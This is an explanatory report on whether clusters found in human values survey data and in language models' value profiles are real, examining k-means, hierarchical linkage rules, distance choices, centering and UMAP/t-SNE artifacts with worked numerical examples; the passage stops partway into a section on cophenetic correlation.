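# Testing Whether Value Clusters in Human and Model Data Are Real

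## What it means to say that values fall into clusters

Cluster analysis is a family of statistical methods that sort units into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Social scientists have used it on surveys of values for decades and have reported blocs of countries and types of people. AI researchers now use it on the people who rate language models' outputs and on the models themselves. But the algorithms return groups from any data, so a report of clusters needs evidence beyond their output.

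Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a typical claim in *Do LLMs Have Values?* They scored about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey, on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including power, tradition and universalism. From these scores they identified "five discrete human values archetypes". The largest, the Curious Idealist, includes 37.1% of respondents, and the smallest, the Dynamic Challenger, about 10.5%. They also matched language models to the archetypes and classified GPT-4.1 as a Dynamic Challenger. Yet they describe the same respondents as a "densely interconnected manifold", roughly a mass of points without breaks. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because few people should fall between discrete archetypes, but many could fall between five portions of a connected mass.

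### Value profiles and the units they describe

A value profile is a list of numbers that describes the values of one unit, which is whatever the analyst clusters. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, each respondent's profile has ten numbers, so each respondent is a point in a ten-dimensional space, and respondents with similar values lie close together. Four kinds of unit matter in this report.

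A country's profile is usually an average over its residents' answers. A person's profile comes from that person's own answers. A rater is someone who judges AI outputs, for example by choosing the better of two replies, and a rater's profile can hold those judgments or the rater's answers to a values questionnaire. For a language model, the researcher has to build the profile from repeated questioning. Zhang and colleagues put 242 WVS items to each of 106 models, against 625 different prompt backgrounds, and computed

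$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{q} \mathbf{w}_q \odot \sum_{a} P(a \mid q)\,\phi(a)$$

Here P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to item q, and φ converts the answer into scores on the ten values. The weights w are +1 for values the item counts for, −1 for values it counts against, and 0 for the rest. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

A result about one kind of unit, such as countries, does not carry over to another, such as people. The averages of two countries can differ clearly while most of their residents overlap, so a bloc of countries is not evidence of a type of person. Zhang and colleagues treat national differences as differences in the mix of archetypes within each population.

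### How k-means and hierarchical clustering produce groups

The most familiar algorithm is k-means, which divides the units into K groups, with K fixed by the analyst. Jain (2009), in *Data clustering*, describes it as a short loop:

1. Start from some initial division into K groups, each with a center.
2. Assign every unit to the nearest center.
3. Move each center to the mean of the units now assigned to it.
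4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no unit changes group.

The loop lowers a quantity called the within-group spread, the sum of squared distances from each unit to the mean of its own group:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in k} \lVert x_i - m_k \rVert^2$$

The total spread T is the same sum, but with every unit measured from the overall mean. The difference T − W is the spread between the group means. Researchers often report it as a share of T and call this share "variance explained".

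Suppose seven people score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a single value scale. K-means with K = 2 will divide them into two groups even though their scores are evenly spaced. If the initial centers are 1 and 2, person 1 is alone at first, and the centers move to 1 and 4.5. Person 2 and then person 3 join the lower group, and the algorithm stops with {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6, 7}. The total sum of squares is 28 and the within-group sum of squares is 7, so the two groups "explain" 75% of the variance. If the initial centers are 6 and 7, the algorithm instead puts person 4 in the lower group, giving {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, which also explain 75%.

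Because the result of k-means depends on its starting points, analysts usually run it many times and keep the division with the smallest W. They cannot choose K this way because, as Jain notes, the squared error keeps falling as K rises and reaches zero when every unit is its own group.

The same thing happens in a single round cloud, where scores follow a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions. Every straight cut through the center works equally well, so the direction of the cut depends on accidents of the sample. The cut explains about 32% of the total variance in two dimensions and about 6% in ten. If correlations among the ten values stretch the cloud until one direction holds half the total variance, the figure rises to about 32% again, although the cloud still has no gap. The share of variance explained therefore depends much more on the shape of the cloud than on whether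 it has gaps. Jain gives a similar demonstration with points scattered evenly over a square, which k-means divides into three clusters when the number of clusters is set to three.

*Endogenous Partitions*, a study of divisions within societies, reports that splitting people into two groups by values and norms lowers a measure of antagonism by 41.51% on average, compared with 1.29% for gender and 2.96% for education. These figures are good evidence that gender and education are poor guides to people's values, but weaker evidence that people fall into two distinct clusters. A split based on the values themselves would lower the measure more than a split by gender even if values varied smoothly, with no distinct clusters.

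Hierarchical clustering starts with each unit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two nearest groups until only one remains. The analyst chooses a linkage rule to measure how near two groups are. The merges form a tree called a dendrogram, and cutting it at some height gives a partition, a division of all units into non-overlapping groups. Because n units always take n − 1 merges, the tree offers a partition into any number of groups from 1 to n, whatever the data look like. Rules for choosing the cut automatically can also go wrong. *Detection of Significant Groups in Hierarchical Clustering by Resampling* reports a test on 10,000 simulated datasets with only one cluster each, in which the algorithm "always generated some partition", although a stricter significance level kept the share of false groups small.

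### Three meanings of "real"

Whether the groups are real depends on what a real group would be, and researchers use the word in at least three senses.

On one reading, a cluster is a crowded region of value space with few units between it and the next cluster. This report uses "distinct cluster" in that sense, which is also what most readers take "discrete archetypes" to mean. The claim that the data contain such clusters can turn out to be false.

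*Components of a mixture.* Here the data come from several populations, each with its own distribution. In symbols, the overall density is

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j f_j(x)$$

where π_j is the share of population j and f_j its distribution. Such populations can exist without any sparse region between them. Two normal distributions of equal size and spread blend into a single hump unless their means lie more than two standard deviations apart. Height is a good example: Toffalini, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda*, put the difference between young men and young women at nearly two standard deviations. A chart of heights in a mixed crowd can therefore show one broad hump, even though two populations produced it.

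Differences in psychology are usually far smaller. Toffalini and colleagues suggest 0.4 standard deviations as a plausible gap between groups on a behavioral measure in cognitive research. Two populations that differed by that much on each of ten uncorrelated values would be about 1.3 standard deviations apart in the ten-dimensional space, still too close to leave a dip between them. The absence of gaps in value data therefore does not rule out hidden subpopulations, but the evidence for them has to come from an assumed shape for each f_j, and that assumption may be wrong. Hennig (2015) points out in *Clustering strategy and method selection* that if the data are not exactly a mixture of finitely many normal distributions, a standard criterion for counting the components will yield more and more of them as the sample grows, because extra components always improve the fit a little.

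Saying that values fall into clusters may just mean that dividing them into groups serves a purpose. Clothing sizes, for example, are useful even though bodies vary smoothly and "medium" is not a distinct kind of person.

The three senses can give different answers for the same distribution. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) gives an example constructed from five normal components. The distribution has only four peaks, because two of the components share a center, and at a suitable density cutoff it has three dense regions. Dividing it by the k-means criterion with K = 5 gives five groups, but they do not match the five components. The question of how many clusters this distribution "really" contains is therefore not definite until one of the senses is chosen.

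### Clusters found in the world and clusters made for a use

Hennig distinguishes realist from constructive aims in clustering. A researcher with a realist aim wants to discover a structure that exists independently of the analysis, such as biological species, while one with a constructive aim wants to divide the data for practical reasons, whether or not the groups differ in any essential way. Van Mechelen, Hennig and Kiers (2023), in *Onset of an outline map to get a hold on the jungle*, make the same distinction between "finding" and "constructing" groups. Members of a found group should share something meaningful beyond the numbers used in the analysis. A constructed group only has to meet a need, such as compressing data or deciding which of several actions each unit should receive.

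Constructed groups can be valuable in their own right. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that nobody can judge a clustering without knowing what its user wants to do with it, so the search for an all-purpose best algorithm is futile. A company can profit from dividing its customers into segments even if the customers vary continuously, with no gaps between segments. If the aim is to represent every unit as closely as possible by one of five typical profiles, the k-means solution is correct by definition, however odd it looks on a plot.

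The two aims are also less distinct than they sound. Hennig observes that sex is a meaningful division of human beings, yet men and women may not differ in their answers to some attitude survey, so a real category need not appear as a cluster. The same people also belong to many real categories at once. A researcher with a realist aim still has to say which kind of structure is of interest and how it would show up in the data, because the data alone cannot settle that.

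A partition constructed for a purpose is justified only if it serves that purpose better than the alternatives, including no partition at all. Its usefulness does not justify claiming in a paper's abstract that "there are five types of people". Value studies often describe their groups as real types, with names like Driven Achiever, when their analysis only supports treating the groups as useful constructions.

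### The rival account: a continuum

The main alternative to distinct clusters is a continuum, in which units vary smoothly and no sparse regions divide them. Toffalini and colleagues use American politics to illustrate the difference. If party loyalty shapes what people think about vaccines and other COVID-19 measures, those opinions should form two clusters. If people instead form their opinions first and then pick a party that matches, the opinions may well form a continuum, even though everyone ends up with one of two party labels.

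Researchers who look for clusters rarely report a continuum. Toffalini and colleagues reviewed 191 studies from 2016 to 2020 that had grouped human participants on cognitive or behavioral measures. The median study had 322 participants and found three clusters, and no research team concluded that there was only one. In 34% of the studies, the researchers tested only for two or more clusters, so they could not have found just one. In another 21%, they did not make clear which numbers of clusters they had tried.

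Correlation between variables is enough to produce false clusters. In one simulation, the team drew 200 artificial people from a single population, with eight variables that correlated at 0.30, a modest level for psychology. A standard mixture method reported two to four clusters in all 1,000 runs. One false cluster scores low on nearly every variable, another scores high on nearly all of them, and any others fall in between. Of the 191 published studies, 48% had clusters that fit this pattern.

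The five WVS archetypes show some of this pattern. The Quiet Conformist, with 24.4% of respondents, has the most uniformly subdued profile across all ten values, while the Dynamic Challenger is high on stimulation, power and self-direction. This is reason for suspicion but not proof, since the other three archetypes differ in ways that a simple low-to-high ordering does not capture. However, the published check would not have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues chose five groups by inspecting the tree and validated the number with the silhouette, an index that compares each unit's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Because the index requires at least two groups, researchers can use it to compare five groups with four or six, but not with one.

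Whether values form distinct clusters or a continuum matters once somebody acts on the groups. Suppose a developer trains a separate reward model for each group of raters. (A reward model learns from human judgments to score a language model's outputs, and those scores are used to train the language model further.) If the raters form distinct clusters, few of them sit near a boundary, each group's average describes its members fairly well, and there is a natural number of reward models to train. None of this holds on a continuum. In the earlier example of seven people, the groups were {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, with means of 2 and 5.5. Persons 3 and 4 differ by one point, but the developer would treat one as a 2 and the other as a 5.5. The number of groups would depend on how many models the developer can afford, and a single reward model that takes the rater's profile as an input may do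 better than any set of separate ones. Training two models could still be worthwhile, since using two group averages instead of one overall average cuts the squared error to a quarter. The same considerations apply to a public policy with one version per "type" of citizen.

### Where an analyst's choices can create a grouping

Hennig, following an earlier list by the statistician Glenn Milligan, names seven points at which someone running a cluster analysis has to decide something:

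- which units to include;
- which variables to measure;
- whether and how to put the variables on a common scale;
- how to measure the distance between two profiles;
- which clustering method to use;
- how many groups to ask for;
- how to interpret and check the result.

Each decision can change the groups. Jain recounts a study of 16 animals described by 13 yes-or-no features. Giving heavy weight to appearance split the animals into mammals and birds, while giving heavy weight to activity split them into predators and non-predators. The choice of method can matter just as much. Toffalini and colleagues ran three methods on the same 200 American students' questionnaire answers. One method produced four groups, and the others each produced two.

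Few studies report how far their groups depend on such decisions. *Clash of Languages* (2026), an exception, measures where language models place the politically neutral position on 14 topics when prompted in each of 16 languages. Hierarchical clustering shows clear blocks of similar languages. The study compared the language groups with the political scientist Samuel Huntington's civilizations, such as the Western, Orthodox and Islamic, under 330 defensible combinations of analyst's choices. It scored the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for chance-level agreement. The median was 0.03, close to chance, and the scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.26.

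## How the choice of distance decides which profiles are alike

Every cluster analysis uses a distance, a rule for expressing how much two value profiles differ as a single number. K-means has Euclidean distance built in, while hierarchical clustering works with any distance the analyst chooses. The two distances most common in research on values can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same people are alike.

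Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. For two profiles x and y with p scores each, it is

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{p}(x_j-y_j)^2}$$

Correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is Pearson's correlation between the two profiles. It is 0 when the profiles rise and fall together exactly, 1 when they are unrelated, and 2 when one rises wherever the other falls.

Suppose three people rate four values on a scale from 1 to 5:

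- A = (5, 4, 5, 4)
- B = (2, 1, 2, 1)
- C = (4, 5, 4, 5)

A and B differ by three points on every value, so their Euclidean distance is √36 = 6. A and C differ by one point on every value, so theirs is √4 = 2, and A is much nearer to C than to B. But A and B have the same priorities, because the first and third values are one point above the others in both profiles. Their correlation is 1 and their correlation distance is 0. C has the reverse priorities, so its correlation distance from A is 2, the largest possible.

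The disagreement comes from the overall level of the ratings. Squared Euclidean distance splits into two parts:

$$d(x,y)^2 = p(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\big[(x_j-\bar{x})-(y_j-\bar{y})\big]^2$$

The first part is the difference in level and the second is the difference in pattern. The total of 36 for A and B comes entirely from level, and the total of 4 for A and C comes entirely from pattern. Correlation distance ignores level. It also rescales every profile to the same spread, so someone who answers (3.1, 3.0, 3.1, 3.0) and barely prefers anything correlates perfectly with A. If the analyst first standardizes every profile to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, squared Euclidean distance equals 2p(1 − r), and the two measures rank all pairs in the same order. Utro (2011), in *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era*, standardized time-course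 data on genes in this way so that Euclidean distance would not be at a disadvantage.

Researchers differ on whether people with opposite priorities should count as alike. *Cluster Analysis of Educational Data* (2015), which groups students by their questionnaire answers, treats negatively correlated students as the most dissimilar. Sociologists who study "construals", or shared ways of connecting one issue with another, often treat such people as alike, because a consistent progressive and a consistent conservative link the same issues together. One of their methods therefore uses the absolute value of r, which makes A and C identical.

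Software cannot determine which of these distances is right. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compares language models and countries by their answers to 14 questions about money. It uses a correlation-based distance, 1 − r, because that gave the best silhouette. But 1 − r behaves like a squared distance, and squaring raises the silhouette even when the groups stay the same. For example, a unit at distance 1 from its own group and 2 from the nearest other group has a silhouette of 0.5. Squaring those distances to 1 and 4 raises it to 0.75.

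### Response style and centering

Whether the gap between A and B matters depends on why B gave such low ratings. B may care less about all four values, or may avoid the top of any scale. Avoiding the top is a response style, a habit of answering that has little to do with the content of the question. Mayer and Siegenthaler (2017), in *Controlling for Culture-Specific Response Styles in the Value of Children Study*, discuss another response style called acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Acquiescence doesn't distort a comparison between groups that share it equally, but it varies considerably across cultures and is stronger in collectivist ones.

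On raw scores, a response style can produce its own cluster. Suppose a fourth person, D = (1, 2, 1, 2), has C's priorities and B's low ratings. K-means with K = 2 now puts A with C and B with D. B and D have opposite priorities and share only their use of the low end of the scale, but an analyst might describe them as people to whom nothing matters much. Raw scores could similarly produce a type that is subdued on every value, like the Quiet Conformist among the five WVS archetypes.

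The usual remedy is centering, which value researchers also call ipsatization. It subtracts each person's mean rating from each of their scores. A and B both become (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), C and D both become (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), and k-means groups people by their priorities. Schwartz recommends the procedure. The theoretical reason, given in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, is that values guide behavior through their importance relative to a person's other values.

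The first drawback of centering is that the mean it removes may carry real information. Rudnev (2020), in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, reviews several accounts of what centering removes, including response style, social desirability and overall motivation, and finds that nobody has shown any one of them to be the sole source. Borg and Bardi found that people with higher mean ratings also report greater well-being, which would be odd if the mean reflected only how people habitually use the scale. *Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values* leaves scores uncentered partly for this reason. It also cites evidence that centering reduces agreement among items meant to measure the same value and makes measurements less comparable across countries.

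Centering also makes each person's scores add up to zero, so nobody can score high on every value. *Controlling for culture-specific response bias using ipsatization and response style indicators* (2015) warns of this "fixed pie". If ten values were unrelated and equally variable, centering would give every pair a correlation of −1/9. With four values, the correlation would be −1/3. Some of the opposition between values in centered data therefore comes from the centering itself. The result also depends on whether the analyst computes the mean from the value items alone or from the whole questionnaire.

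Correlation also discards the scale's neutral point. Cuerno, Galaz-García and colleagues (2024), in *Finding patterns of meaning*, imagine two respondents who both somewhat agree with deporting undocumented migrants and with ending background checks for guns. One somewhat disagrees with a freeze on Medicaid, the public health insurance program, and the other strongly agrees with it. On a seven-point scale they score (5, 5, 3) and (5, 5, 7). After centering, the second respondent has negative scores on two policies they support, and the correlation between the two people is −1, although they gave the same answer to two of the three questions. For someone who answers 5 to all three, correlation is undefined because the answers don't vary.

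Since neither treatment is clearly correct, a researcher can run the analysis both ways. *On being better than average in values*, a study of how people rate their own values against those of others, reports raw and centered results and finds them highly consistent. A researcher can likewise compare the clusters from raw and centered profiles. If the clusters differ, they depend on an assumption about what a low average rating means.

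### Published attitude groups under four similarity rules

Cuerno and colleagues show how much the similarity rule can matter with real respondents. They used 611 people's answers to 29 political questions in the 2004 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The sociologists Delia Baldassarri and Amir Goldberg had earlier sorted such answers into three groups. In the first, opinions line up from liberal to conservative on every issue. In the second, people who are progressive on economics tend to be traditional on moral questions. In the third, the "agnostics", opinions are largely unconnected.

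The reanalysis scored the similarity of two respondents in four ways. Relational class analysis, the original method, compares the gaps between pairs of answers. Recursive relational class analysis, a later variant, uses the differences between those gaps. Correlational class analysis uses the absolute value of the correlation between the two respondents' answers. Bipolar class analysis, which Cuerno and colleagues propose, records only whether answers move between support and rejection. Cuerno and colleagues also applied all four methods to 1,532 people's ratings of 17 kinds of music in the 1993 General Social Survey.

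| Similarity rule | Political opinions, 2004 | Musical taste, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 3 groups: liberal–conservative (30%), economic–moral trade-off (38%), agnostic (31%) | 3 groups: broad or narrow taste, highbrow–lowbrow, contemporary–traditional |
| Correlational | 3 groups, all versions of liberal–conservative | 4 groups: three of broad or narrow taste, one contemporary–traditional |
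| Recursive relational | 4 groups, all versions of liberal–conservative | 4 groups: three of broad or narrow taste, one contemporary–traditional |
| Bipolar | 2 groups: liberal–conservative (46%), economic–racial trade-off (54%) | 2 groups: highbrow–lowbrow, contemporary–traditional |

The agnostics and the group in which economic and moral views diverge each appear under only one rule. The bipolar rule replaces the latter group with one in which economic views are negatively related to views on race. In the music data, the bipolar rule removes the division between broad and narrow taste, which is the largest division under each of the other three rules.

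Some of the methods also delete weak similarities before grouping, and do so in different ways, so this comparison does not test the similarity rule alone. The published groups depend on all of these choices together. The reanalysis also does not establish that the bipolar groups are the true ones. They predict party identification better than the other methods' groups do, with an adjusted R² of 0.24 against 0.15 to 0.16, but this is stronger evidence that the groups are useful than that they are separate. In simulations with two to four real groups, the bipolar method found the right number in 40% of datasets and its closest rival in 34%. When the simulated data had only one group, with no connections between opinions, all four methods did poorly.

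### Scales, weights and repeated items

Before computing any distance, the analyst has to put the answers on a common scale. If answers are spread evenly over the options, a ten-point item has a variance of 8.25 and a four-point item has a variance of 1.25. Without rescaling, one ten-point item counts as much in squared Euclidean distance as six or seven four-point items.

Rescaling every item to run from 0 to 1 solves only part of the problem, because the same answer can still get different values on different items. Cuerno and colleagues point out that "agree" becomes 1 on a three-point item, 0.75 on a five-point item and 0.83 on a seven-point item.

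A more common solution is standardizing, which subtracts the sample mean of each item and divides by its standard deviation. *A word on standardization in longitudinal studies* distinguishes this from centering, which compares an answer with the same person's other answers rather than with other people's answers to the same question. Standardizing therefore leaves response style in place. It also gives rare answers more weight in the distance. If half the sample says yes to an item, a yes and a no are 2 standard deviations apart. If only 2% say no, they are about 7 apart, so a few people who disagree with the rest on one question can form a separate cluster.

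Standardizing items gives them equal weight, but topics can still have unequal weight if some are covered by more items than others. The short version of Schwartz's questionnaire in the WVS has two items for universalism and one for each of the other nine values. An analyst who clusters the eleven items as they stand counts universalism twice. Items that overlap in meaning have the same effect, but it is harder to notice. Three near-identical questions about religion triple its weight, which makes the analysis more likely to split people by religion.

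Mahalanobis distance corrects for such overlap by using S, the matrix of variances and covariances among the items:

$$d_M(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}S^{-1}(x-y)}$$

*An Investigation into Distance Measures in Cluster Analysis* (2024) examines whether any conclusive evidence favors Mahalanobis distance over Euclidean distance. Mahalanobis distance corrects for correlations between variables, but real clusters also create correlations, so the correction can shrink the gaps between them. Suppose two equal groups have means 4 units apart along some direction, with a standard deviation of 1 inside each group. The whole sample then has a standard deviation of about 2.2 in that direction, and the correction shrinks the gap to about 1.8, while distances along directions where the groups don't differ may not shrink at all.

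### Principal components before clustering

Many analysts first reduce the items to a few principal components, which are new axes, each a weighted sum of the items. The first axis follows the direction in which the units vary most, and each later axis follows the direction of greatest variance that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Euclidean distances stay the same if the analyst keeps all the components but change if the analyst drops some.

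The components kept are those with the most variance, which may not be the ones that separate groups. If ten raw value scores all correlate at 0.3, the first component is a person's average rating and holds 37% of the variance. Clustering on that component sorts people into high and low raters. Discarding the low-variance components could hide two groups that differ sharply on one value with little overall variance.

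The number of components also affects which profiles look alike. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, studied data in which each profile describes the gene activity of one cell. Reducing the data to a higher number of components largely preserved the ratio between the largest and smallest distances in a set of cells. With only two components, points that were all equally far apart could show outliers and structure that did not exist.

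### How UMAP pictures can create islands

Papers often show clusters on a two-dimensional map made with UMAP or t-SNE, an older related method. Both methods place units so that near neighbors in the full data tend to stay close on the map. They give much less weight to the distances between far-apart units, so the width of a gap on the map has no fixed meaning.

The mathematics of t-SNE makes the problem plain. It computes how strongly unit i is tied to unit j as

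$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

where σ sets the size of the neighborhood around i. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, which cancels, so the picture stays the same. Take two groups with distances of 1 inside each group and 10 between them, which gives a silhouette of 0.9. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance turns these into about 100.0 and 100.5. The silhouette falls to 0.005, and t-SNE can still draw the same two islands.

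Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that t-SNE can produce a perfectly clustered picture from data with almost no separation. They also built a counterpart to a real dataset of 2,638 cells. The counterpart had far weaker clusters, but its t-SNE picture was nearly indistinguishable from the original's. The extreme cases require points that are almost equally far apart, which takes very many dimensions. Thousands of people with ten value scores each cannot meet that condition, but a hundred language models described by several hundred raw answers could come much closer.

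t-SNE can make overlapping groups look separate even when the data have only two dimensions. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, drew 500 points from two overlapping normal distributions in a plane, where an ordinary scatter plot would have shown the overlap. With a large neighborhood setting, t-SNE pushed the points in the overlap toward one group or the other, so the groups looked tighter and better separated than they were. With a small setting, it split the data into many small clusters. The researchers found similar patterns in related methods.

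UMAP can likewise remove evidence that two clusters have no gap between them. In *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022), it moved outliers and scattered points between two clusters into the clusters themselves, so the map could not show how many points had been between them. *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, warns that it can find structure in noise, especially in small samples. Samples of countries or language models are usually small enough for this warning to apply.

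*UMAP reveals cryptic population structure and phenotype heterogeneity in large genomic cohorts* reports that setting UMAP to use 5 neighbors instead of the default 15 can split off clusters of relatives, and that clusters can change position from one run to the next. It recommends showing results for a range of settings and following up with statistical tests.

Chari and Pachter measured the distortion. For each cell, they listed the 30 nearest neighbors in the full data and the 30 nearest on the map, then computed the share of all the listed cells that appeared on only one list. The average was consistently above 70%, so the lists typically shared fewer than about 14 of their 30 neighbors. In two datasets, the ratio between the largest and smallest distances in a set of cells grew by a factor of 4 to 200. They also applied UMAP to a "Swiss roll", a continuous sheet rolled up in three dimensions,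 and at some settings UMAP split the sheet into separate islands.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied that preserving distances is the wrong standard. A cell's neighbors on a UMAP or t-SNE map predicted its type correctly over 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% on a map of two principal components. The UMAP and t-SNE maps also separated the true classes in a simulation. This is good evidence that the maps can show real groups, but not that every island on a map is a real group. Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouettes on the maps than in the full data, and they advise checking any finding from a map in the original dimensions. For value profiles, that means computing the silhouette from the full list of scores, because one computed from UMAP coordinates can be high even when the profiles overlap.

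## How linkage rules and cut heights shape the groups

Hierarchical clustering compares groups of units as well as individual units. The linkage rule defines how to compare groups, so two rules can produce different groups from the same distances between units.

### Four linkage rules

At each step, the algorithm merges the two groups with the smallest linkage value and records that value as the height of the merge. For two groups A and B, the four most common rules are

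$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{single:}\quad & \min_{a\in A,\,b\in B} d(a,b)\\
\text{complete:}\quad & \max_{a\in A,\,b\in B} d(a,b)\\
\text{average:}\quad & \frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B} d(a,b)\\
\text{Ward:}\quad & \frac{|A||B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert m_A-m_B\rVert^2
\end{aligned}
$$

where |A| is the number of units in A and m_A is their mean. Single linkage uses the closest pair of units, complete linkage the farthest pair, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. Ward's value is the amount by which the merge raises W, the within-group spread that k-means also tries to keep low. Zammarchi and Maranzano (2024), in *Mapping climate change awareness through spatial hierarchical clustering*, used Ward's rule to group countries by how much their residents know about climate change.

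The first three rules work with any distance. *Data Aggregation for Hierarchical Clustering* (2023) points out that Ward's rule needs squared distances and is closely tied to Euclidean distance. Analysts can still use Ward's rule to compare profiles by correlation, because 1 − r is already proportional to the squared Euclidean distance between standardized profiles, so squaring it again would be a mistake.

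Many other rules are possible. In the 1960s Lance and Williams found a single formula, which *Distributed Lance-William Clustering Algorithm* (2017) uses, for the distance from a newly merged group A ∪ B to any other group C:

$$d(A\cup B,\,C)=\lambda_1\,d(A,C)+\lambda_2\,d(B,C)+\mu\,d(A,B)+\nu\,\lvert d(A,C)-d(B,C)\rvert$$

In the Lance–Williams formula, when both λ coefficients are 1/2 and μ is 0, setting ν to −1/2 gives single linkage and setting it to +1/2 gives complete linkage. Any value in between gives another rule. *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* (2011) quotes Lance and Williams as saying that the formula can "generate an infinite set of new strategies".

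### Five scores with no gap

Suppose five people score 0, 2, 4.1, 6.3 and 8.6 on one value scale. The scores are almost evenly spaced, with gaps of 2, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. All four rules first merge 0 with 2. Single linkage then adds 4.1, 6.3 and 8.6 to that group one at a time. The other three rules instead merge 4.1 with 6.3, because their distance from 4.1 to the pair {0, 2} depends partly on the farther member, 0.

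| Rule | Heights of the four merges | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 2, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 | {0, 2, 4.1, 6.3} and {8.6} |
| Complete | 2, 2.2, 4.5, 8.6 | {0, 2} and {4.1, 6.3, 8.6} |
| Average | 2, 2.2, 3.4, 5.3 | {0, 2} and {4.1, 6.3, 8.6} |
| Ward | 2, 2.4, 7.7, 34.1 | {0, 2} and {4.1, 6.3, 8.6} |

Three of the four linkage rules give the same division, which accounts for 74% of the variance. But the boundary falls in the second-narrowest gap in the data. The person at 4.1 is closer to the person at 2, who is in the other group, than to anyone in their own group.

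Agreement between methods, which researchers often treat as evidence that groups are real, can also come from a shared bias. Here the three rules agree because they all penalize extending a group that is already wide. The same concern applies to voting among algorithms. Kempen, Meier and colleagues (2019), in *Optimized Multi-Algorithm Voting*, note that earlier studies of cultures found different numbers of country clusters depending on the algorithm. They combined several algorithms by vote and sorted 57 countries into 12 clusters by work-related values. Voting makes the result depend less on one analyst's choice of algorithm, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of the algorithms share. A vote among the four rules above would return {0, 2} and {4.1, 6.3, 8.6} by three to one because three of the rules have the same bias.

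### The typical bias of each rule

Single linkage is prone to chaining, in which a group grows by one near neighbor at a time until its ends are far apart, as happened with 0 and 6.3. Chaining can also hide real clusters. If fifty people score near 0, fifty score near 10, and nine others score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, single linkage can join the two large groups through those nine people at a height of only 1. When the data form a continuum, single linkage usually yields one very large group and a few stragglers. The manual of the statistics company SAS describes this as a tendency to "chop off tails of distributions".

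Complete linkage limits the width of a group because the height of each merge equals the largest distance between any two members of the new group. One extreme member can therefore keep two otherwise similar groups apart. Average linkage is a compromise between single and complete linkage.

Ward's rule tends to give compact groups of similar size because it multiplies the squared distance between two groups' means by |A||B| / (|A| + |B|). This factor is 1/2 for two single units but 25 for two groups of fifty, so with the same distance between means, merging the two large groups increases the within-group sum of squares fifty times as much. Adding a lone unit to a large group increases it much less. Adding someone five points away from the mean of a hundred people has about the same effect as merging two groups of fifty whose means are one point apart. Applied to a continuum of countries,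 Ward's rule is therefore likely to return a few sizeable blocs, which look much more like a finding than the single large group and stray units that single linkage gives.

### Cut height and the look of a tree

Cutting a dendrogram keeps only the merges below the cut, and the cut height means something different under each linkage rule. After a complete-linkage cut at height h, no group contains two units more than h apart. After a single-linkage cut at h, any two units in different groups are more than h apart, which is closer to what readers expect of distinct clusters. In the five-score example, single linkage gives two groups only for cuts between 2.2 and 2.3, while complete linkage gives two groups for any cut between 4.5 and 8.6.

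A linkage rule can produce a big jump in height even when no gap separates the groups. People often cut a tree where the branches are longest because they assume such a jump marks a merge of unlike groups. In the Ward tree for the five scores, Ward's formula produces a jump from 7.7 to 34.1, and a reader would take the two long branches for two clusters. Some software takes the square root of each height, which shrinks the ratio between the last two heights from 4.4 to 2.1 without changing any group. Under single linkage the ratio is 1.05, and the tree correctly shows that nothing separates the groups.

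Published cuts often rest on judgment. Zhang and colleagues picked their five archetypes by inspecting a tree. *Worldwide clustering of the corruption perception* (2015) also marked its groups of countries by eye. Average and complete linkage gave very similar groups there, while Ward's rule split one of them in two. *Cluster Analysis of Educational Data* used a numerical criterion, the inconsistency coefficient, which compares the height of a merge with those of the merges just beneath it. It rejected merges with a coefficient above 1.6 and sorted 124 students into four groups, but acknowledged that the threshold is arbitrary. One of the accepted merges had a coefficient of 1.6, so a slightly lower threshold would have produced more groups.

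A dendrogram also suggests that small groups nest naturally inside larger ones, like species inside genera. The nesting is automatic, because the algorithm never undoes a merge. *A Data Mining Approach for Detecting Collusion in Unproctored Online Exams* (2023) warns that clustering algorithms impose a hierarchy that "does not have to exist". In a tree, the distance between two units is the height at which they first join. Such distances always satisfy

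$$t(x,y)\le\max\{t(x,z),\,t(y,z)\}$$

for any three units, so among the three distances the two largest must be equal. The scores 0, 2 and 4.1 are 2, 2.1 and 4.1 apart, which is nowhere near satisfying this. A tree can represent them only by distorting the distances.

### The cophenetic correlation

The cophenetic correlation measures that distortion. It is the ordinary correlation, over all pairs of units, between the original distances d and the tree distances t:

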